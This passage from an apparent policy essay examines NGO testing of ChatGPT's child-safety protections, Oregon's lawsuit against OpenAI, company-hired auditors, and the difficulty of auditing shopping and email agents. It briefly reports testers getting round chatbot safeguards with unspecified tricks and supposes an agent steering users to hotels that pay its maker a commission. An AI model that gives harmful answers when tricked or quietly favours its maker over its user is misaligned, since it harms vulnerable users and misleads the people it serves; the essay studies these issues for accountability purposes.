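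Outsiders can't settle the dispute over hotlines because only OpenAI has the data, and the increase it cites does not answer the criticism. Suppose that in one month ChatGPT showed a hotline message in 1,000 of the 1,300 conversations with teenagers that needed one, and the next month in 1,200 of 1,700 (invented figures). The number of messages would have risen by a fifth, but the share of these conversations that included one would have fallen from 77 to 71 per cent. OpenAI would have to publish both the number of messages shown and the number of conversations that needed one, or let a vetted researcher calculate the share.

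In November CCDH published another test of ChatGPT's protections for children. It judged 41 per cent of the responses harmful, and 82 per cent when the testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The 41 per cent can't safely be compared with the previous year's 53 per cent, because the prompts may have changed and the 2025 researchers also seem to have used a few such tricks.

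The two groups also seem to disagree. Fried reports that the institute found ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Seven weeks later, CCDH said that ChatGPT had recommended ways to self-harm and drugs that induce vomiting. Part of the difference may come from how they define harm. In its test of OpenAI's reporting form, CCDH counted any information that could enable self-harm or an eating disorder, so even a list of dangerous diets that warns readers against them can count. The tricks may explain some of the rest. Companies can exploit such differences, and the groups would be more persuasive if they agreed on and published one set of prompts and one definition of harm.

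Tests that use single prompts may also miss harm that builds up slowly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, has designed a test for longer exchanges. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) examines antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants in three phases: priming, reinforcement and escalation in behaviour. The test checks whether a chatbot interrupts a conversation heading towards extremism or keeps it going. Longer exchanges are closer to how people use chatbots, but they require more interpretation, and two testers may read the same conversation differently.

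### From a test to a lawsuit

Public prosecutors can turn such tests into legal cases. On 17 November 2026, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, more than 150 times the most that Meta could owe Bits of Freedom. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) refers to "multiple studies" showing that ChatGPT exposes children to harmful messages. CCDH says *Fake Friend* is helping Oregon's case, according to Newsroom America.

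The department's announcement does not attribute the studies to anyone, so the extent of CCDH's contribution is uncertain. But OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that, according to Rayfield, no particular incident in Oregon led to the suit, and a state that doesn't build its case on one family's loss needs systematic evidence more. The complaint also alleges that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens are easy to bypass and that parents received no alerts about dangerous topics, much as the Youth AI Safety Institute had found a month earlier.

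Oregon accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law by telling parents that ChatGPT was safe for children. Platforms have constitutional protection in the United States for the way they rank posts, and an AI company might claim the same for its chatbot's answers. It would find that defence harder to use for a false statement about its own product. NGO tests are also useful in such a case, because the court must compare what the company promised with what the product did. NGOs can test each new promise too, such as alerts to parents.

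Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, also over the effects on teenagers. The company says it will keep working with experts and adding safeguards. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after *Fake Friend* appeared, though CCDH was one of many critics at the time.

CCDH has acted here as a "fire alarm" in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, alerting officials to possible violations, and several prosecutors have responded. But no NGO controls the cases, so a state can settle on terms the group opposes. Oregon's suit is still only a claim, so it has reached only the public attention stage of the ladder.

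### Auditors that the companies hire

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are to hire their auditors. The plan carries out voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

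Auditors can still criticise a company that pays them. Companies also choose and pay their auditors under the DSA, yet most of the audits published in 2025 were negative overall. But the law sets the duties these auditors must check and makes their reports public, and the Commission can fine a company for what the reports reveal. A voluntary scheme would need most of these conditions before a bad report could do more than embarrass a company.

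Control over publication probably matters more than the source of funding. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from industry, including some companies whose products it evaluates, but says that it alone decides what to publish. Its published verdict on ChatGPT was very harsh. An auditor who reports only to a company's board could find the same faults without parents learning of them.

Auditors with access to OpenAI's records could nevertheless count how often ChatGPT missed a teenager in crisis, which no NGO can do, and settle the argument about hotlines. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism suggests a way to connect NGOs with auditors, by letting public interest groups propose questions for the auditors and read the full answers. Otherwise, the company and a firm it has hired will decide which faults to look for. The promise of an audit could even weaken outside groups, as the advertisers'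 alliance GARM did when Facebook cited it to the civil rights campaign, because a company with an auditor can tell an NGO that somebody is already checking.

### Agents that buy, book and send email

Companies now offer agents that can browse the web, write emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. An agent's choices can cost people money even if every word it writes is harmless. For example, one asked to book a hotel may choose a hotel that pays the agent's maker a commission. The user sees only the confirmation, without the alternatives that a list of search results would have shown.

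Agents also affect people who never chose to use them. Someone may receive an email full of false claims, or a small shop may lose its customers because agents never select it. Neither can inspect the agent, and neither has a contract with the company behind it. Olson's problem is worse here than with feeds, because people who each lose a little may not know that they share a grievance.

Agents are easier to study than chatbots in one respect, because their actions leave records such as receipts, sent emails and shop orders. Consumer associations have long made anonymous test purchases. They could give 40 agents the same shopping list, change one detail at a time, such as the user's postcode or brand of phone, and compare the prices each agent paid with the best available that day.

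The expense would soon stop most groups. If each test purchase cost €30, running as many tests as the Youth AI Safety Institute had prompts would tie up €120,000 before refunds, nearly four times the Digital Freedom Fund's average grant. Every test account would also need a payment card and a convincing identity, which would make the accounts easier for a company to spot and block. Testers would have to protect real sellers and recipients too, since sending a thousand unwanted emails to prove that an agent will send them causes some of the harm being investigated.

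No civil society group appears to have published such a test yet. CCDH, the Youth AI Safety Institute and ISD all judged what chatbots wrote, and none gave a chatbot access to an inbox or a bank card. It is also unclear which legal duties would apply, because the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and paying for a hotel room isn't a search. A user whose agent makes an unwanted purchase will probably have to complain first to the shop or the bank, and the company that built the agent can argue that the user authorised the purchase.

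A group helping such users would need a record of what the agent did and why. The GDPR already lets people request their personal data, and noyb has spent years enforcing that right against companies such as Netflix. A log of an agent's actions in someone's own accounts should count as that person's data, though it may not explain the agent's choices. Users could give these logs to a consumer association, which could look for patterns across thousands of purchases that no single buyer would notice. This would cost much less than test purchases, but it would have the usual weaknesses of donated data and would depend on companies answering requests faster than Netflix did.
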